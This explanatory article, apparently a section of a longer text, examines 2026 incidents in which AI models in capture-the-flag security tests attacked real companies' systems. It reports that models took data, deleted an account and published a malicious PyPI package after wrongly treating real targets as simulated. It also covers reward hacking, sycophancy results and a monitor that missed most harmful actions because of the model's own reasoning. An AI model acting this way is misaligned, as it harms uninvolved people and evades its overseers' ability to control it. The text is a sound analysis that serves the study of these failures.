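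The invented word helped most against dangerous advice. After stratified inoculation for advice about extreme sports, typing the English request made 32% of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 0.1% after training with the invented word. Qwen and Gemma kept the wanted trait, historical background, but OLMo lost part of it. The basic adapter did worse in this comparison because it erased the wanted trait and weakened the trigger on only two of the three models.

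The behaviour returns when Africa and Holmes put the word back, so it remains in the model. An automatic search with access to the weights also found strange strings of text that restored much of the behaviour in Gemma and some of it in OLMo. Deleting the word also doesn't help when the behaviour appears without any request. On the arithmetic task, Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 27.4% with the invented word and 17.7% with stratified prompting in English.

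## Security tests whose targets turned out to be real

A developer can have a good reason to ask a model for behaviour that would usually be harmful. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, testers measure a model's hacking skills by asking it to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Breaking in is the assigned task if the system belongs to the exercise, but it wrongs an outside company if the system belongs to that company. The prompt is the same in both cases, so the model has to work out whose system it is.

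In 2026, Claude models got this wrong in four separate tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on July 30. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added the fourth on September 9 and revised Anthropic's judgement of the first three.

### Four incidents

Anthropic told every model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. The environments came from an outside firm called Irregular. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

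The fourth incident happened in January, and the earliest of the other three in April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the January incident. A later search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

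| Model | What happened in the exercise | How the model described the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget of text |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | A real company taking part in the exercise | It lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
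| Mythos 5 | It reached the internet early on | Simulated | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Part of a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Opus 4.7 obtained several hundred rows of a company's data and deleted a user's account. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command for doing so did not work.

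### Real targets and permitted targets

Whether an attack on a real company's system is wrong depends on whether the company has agreed to it. Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and apparently assumed that the company had agreed to a test. When Anthropic's researchers interrupted copies of the run with questions, 89% of the time the model answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time it answered that it had permission to enter the system. On average, it gave a 47% probability that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that the system was built for the exercise, and 25% that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

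The researchers also replayed parts of the run with edited evidence. Opus 4.7 acted against the company's site in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate (67%). Adding a notice that forbade access lowered it to 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A direct prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. The model therefore held back when told it lacked permission, but it raised the question of permission on its own in only 1.5% of replays.

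### How sure a model should be

Suppose that capturing the flag is worth 1, attacking an outside company does harm H, and stopping is worth 0. If p is the probability that the target is an outside company that has not agreed to the test, then

expected value of attacking = (1 − p) × 1 − p × H

Attacking is better than stopping only if p is below 1/(1 + H). The table gives the expected value for several cases.

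| Probability of an outside target | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | −0.01 | −9.01 |
| 5% | 0.45 | −4.05 | −49.05 |
| 25% | −1.75 | −24.25 | −249.25 |

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 partway through its run how likely its target was to be real outside infrastructure, and the model answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less and argued that its next step was not yet the harmful one. If the harm is 100 times the value of the flag, even a 1% chance is slightly too high to justify an attack. At Opus 4.7's figure of 25%, an attack would be justified only if the harm were less than three times the value of the flag. The true ratio is unknown but probably large, since attacking by mistake harms strangers, while stopping by mistake loses the testers only one result.

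The delivery robot with the hidden goal could try one end of the corridor and turn back, losing only a few steps. A model can't undo an attack, so it should first check whether the target is real. With p = 5% and H = 100, a perfect check with a penalty of 0.05 raises the expected value to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which is better than stopping.

The internal research model checked at length and wrongly concluded that the internet it had access to was a replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. If a check misses a real target 75% of the time, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.75 × 100 − 0.05 = −2.85, and the model would do better to stop without checking.

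### A false statement and a missing limit

The instructions falsely said that the models had no internet access, which gave a model that believed them a reason to treat any website it reached as fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that this contributed to the incidents. The size of the effect is unknown because the replays Anthropic reported changed the evidence the models saw later and did not test what happens without the false statement.

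The false statement can't explain everything Mythos 5 did. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access for a separate test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute found that it continued even after testers told it that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

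For Opus 4.7, the missing limit on targets probably mattered more than the false statement, because the model had already recognised that the company was real. The goal "Find the flag" was underspecified because it could mean searching only inside the exercise or searching anywhere.

Anthropic now advises testers to list the permitted targets and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". This instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open by mistake, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false. But a model can become less likely to follow an instruction during a long run. In replays from a run of nearly 1,900 actions, the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to attack only the systems named in its task. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns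 earlier.

### Evidence the models discounted

Mythos 5 received many signs that its surroundings were real. When the researchers showed individual results from its run to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Part of this gap may be reasonable, since the copies had not seen the statement that there was no internet access. But that statement was present throughout the run, and the model's answers still changed. The model acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers soon after it settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. Some of the later changes coincided with points where the system condensed the record of the run, so lost information may also have contributed.

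Changing what the model wrote about its surroundings also had little effect on its actions. Just before it committed to the plan, extra signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. It abandoned its original route in every replay only when told explicitly that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it still looked for a simulated alternative. This is good evidence that the model acted recklessly, as well as being biased in how it read its situation.

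The internal research model was less extreme, counting 31% of the evidence from its checks as signs of a real internet, while a separate copy counted 66%. Anthropic's July report had called the model's decision to stop encouraging. But when the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

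Mythos 5 may have known its targets were real, but this is still conjecture. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words produced a "this is real" signal in 19% of the actions where the model referred to a simulation. These tools sometimes produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

### A habit from training?

Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this makes models more likely to conclude that they are in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by correctly pointing out that a website or program was simulated. Some of the tasks had no working solution.

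As with the red parcels for cell 5, this kind of training gives the same reward to a model that recognises simulations and one that assumes everything is simulated. That makes the explanation plausible, but the training records don't confirm it. The behaviour became less common during Mythos 5's training, whereas a habit that training consistently rewarded should have become more common. Anthropic found no single root cause.

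There is better evidence that training can weaken the habit. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks that contain a legitimate obstacle and reward the model only for accepting it. On a scale from 1 to 10, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The company had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now thinks this was a mistake.

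Another experiment tested whether reward hacking could be a cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments with exploitable rewards, and it attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. Reward hacking can therefore lead to this behaviour, but the experiment does not establish that it caused the four incidents.

### Meta and Google

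Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like other companies' models, and promised a full account after an investigation. Meta did not say in the statement whether the model had recognised its target as real.

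Google's incidents happened in May but became public only in September, after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during an exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real business. Google said that the model stopped each time it recognised a real company and had "acted appropriately". Others called the incidents a serious failure of containment. If Google's account is right, Gemini responded to the evidence better than Opus 4.7 did, but only after it had entered the systems. Whether it acted appropriately depends on what information it had beforehand, and Google's statement does not include the transcripts needed to judge that.

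Irregular described Google's case as the "same issue" that labs had already reported, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. That supports a shared engineering cause, but it is not evidence that the models reasoned in the same way.

### An engineering error or a fault in the models

In July, Anthropic considered its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Many security specialists took a similar view. McKerchar had called the Hugging Face breach mainly a containment story, and in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecurityInfoWatch, in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, "don't rely on intent, rely on controls." Anthropic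 still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed.

By September, however, the company had decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the misconfiguration. It does not consider them a new kind of misalignment, because the models pursued only their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they had done. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate all four incidents.

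The case for a fault in the model is strongest for Mythos 5. In a simulated version of the test, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12–39% for seven other Claude models. These rates show that models differ greatly under similar conditions, but they don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions and any model that concluded the setting was fake was right. The engineering explanation fits Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 better. A clear prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely, and a working exit command might have ended the early Opus 4.6's run before it reached anyone else's system.

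Better controls would have prevented the harm in all four cases, but some controls can repeat a model's mistake about its context. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of Mythos 5's run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.
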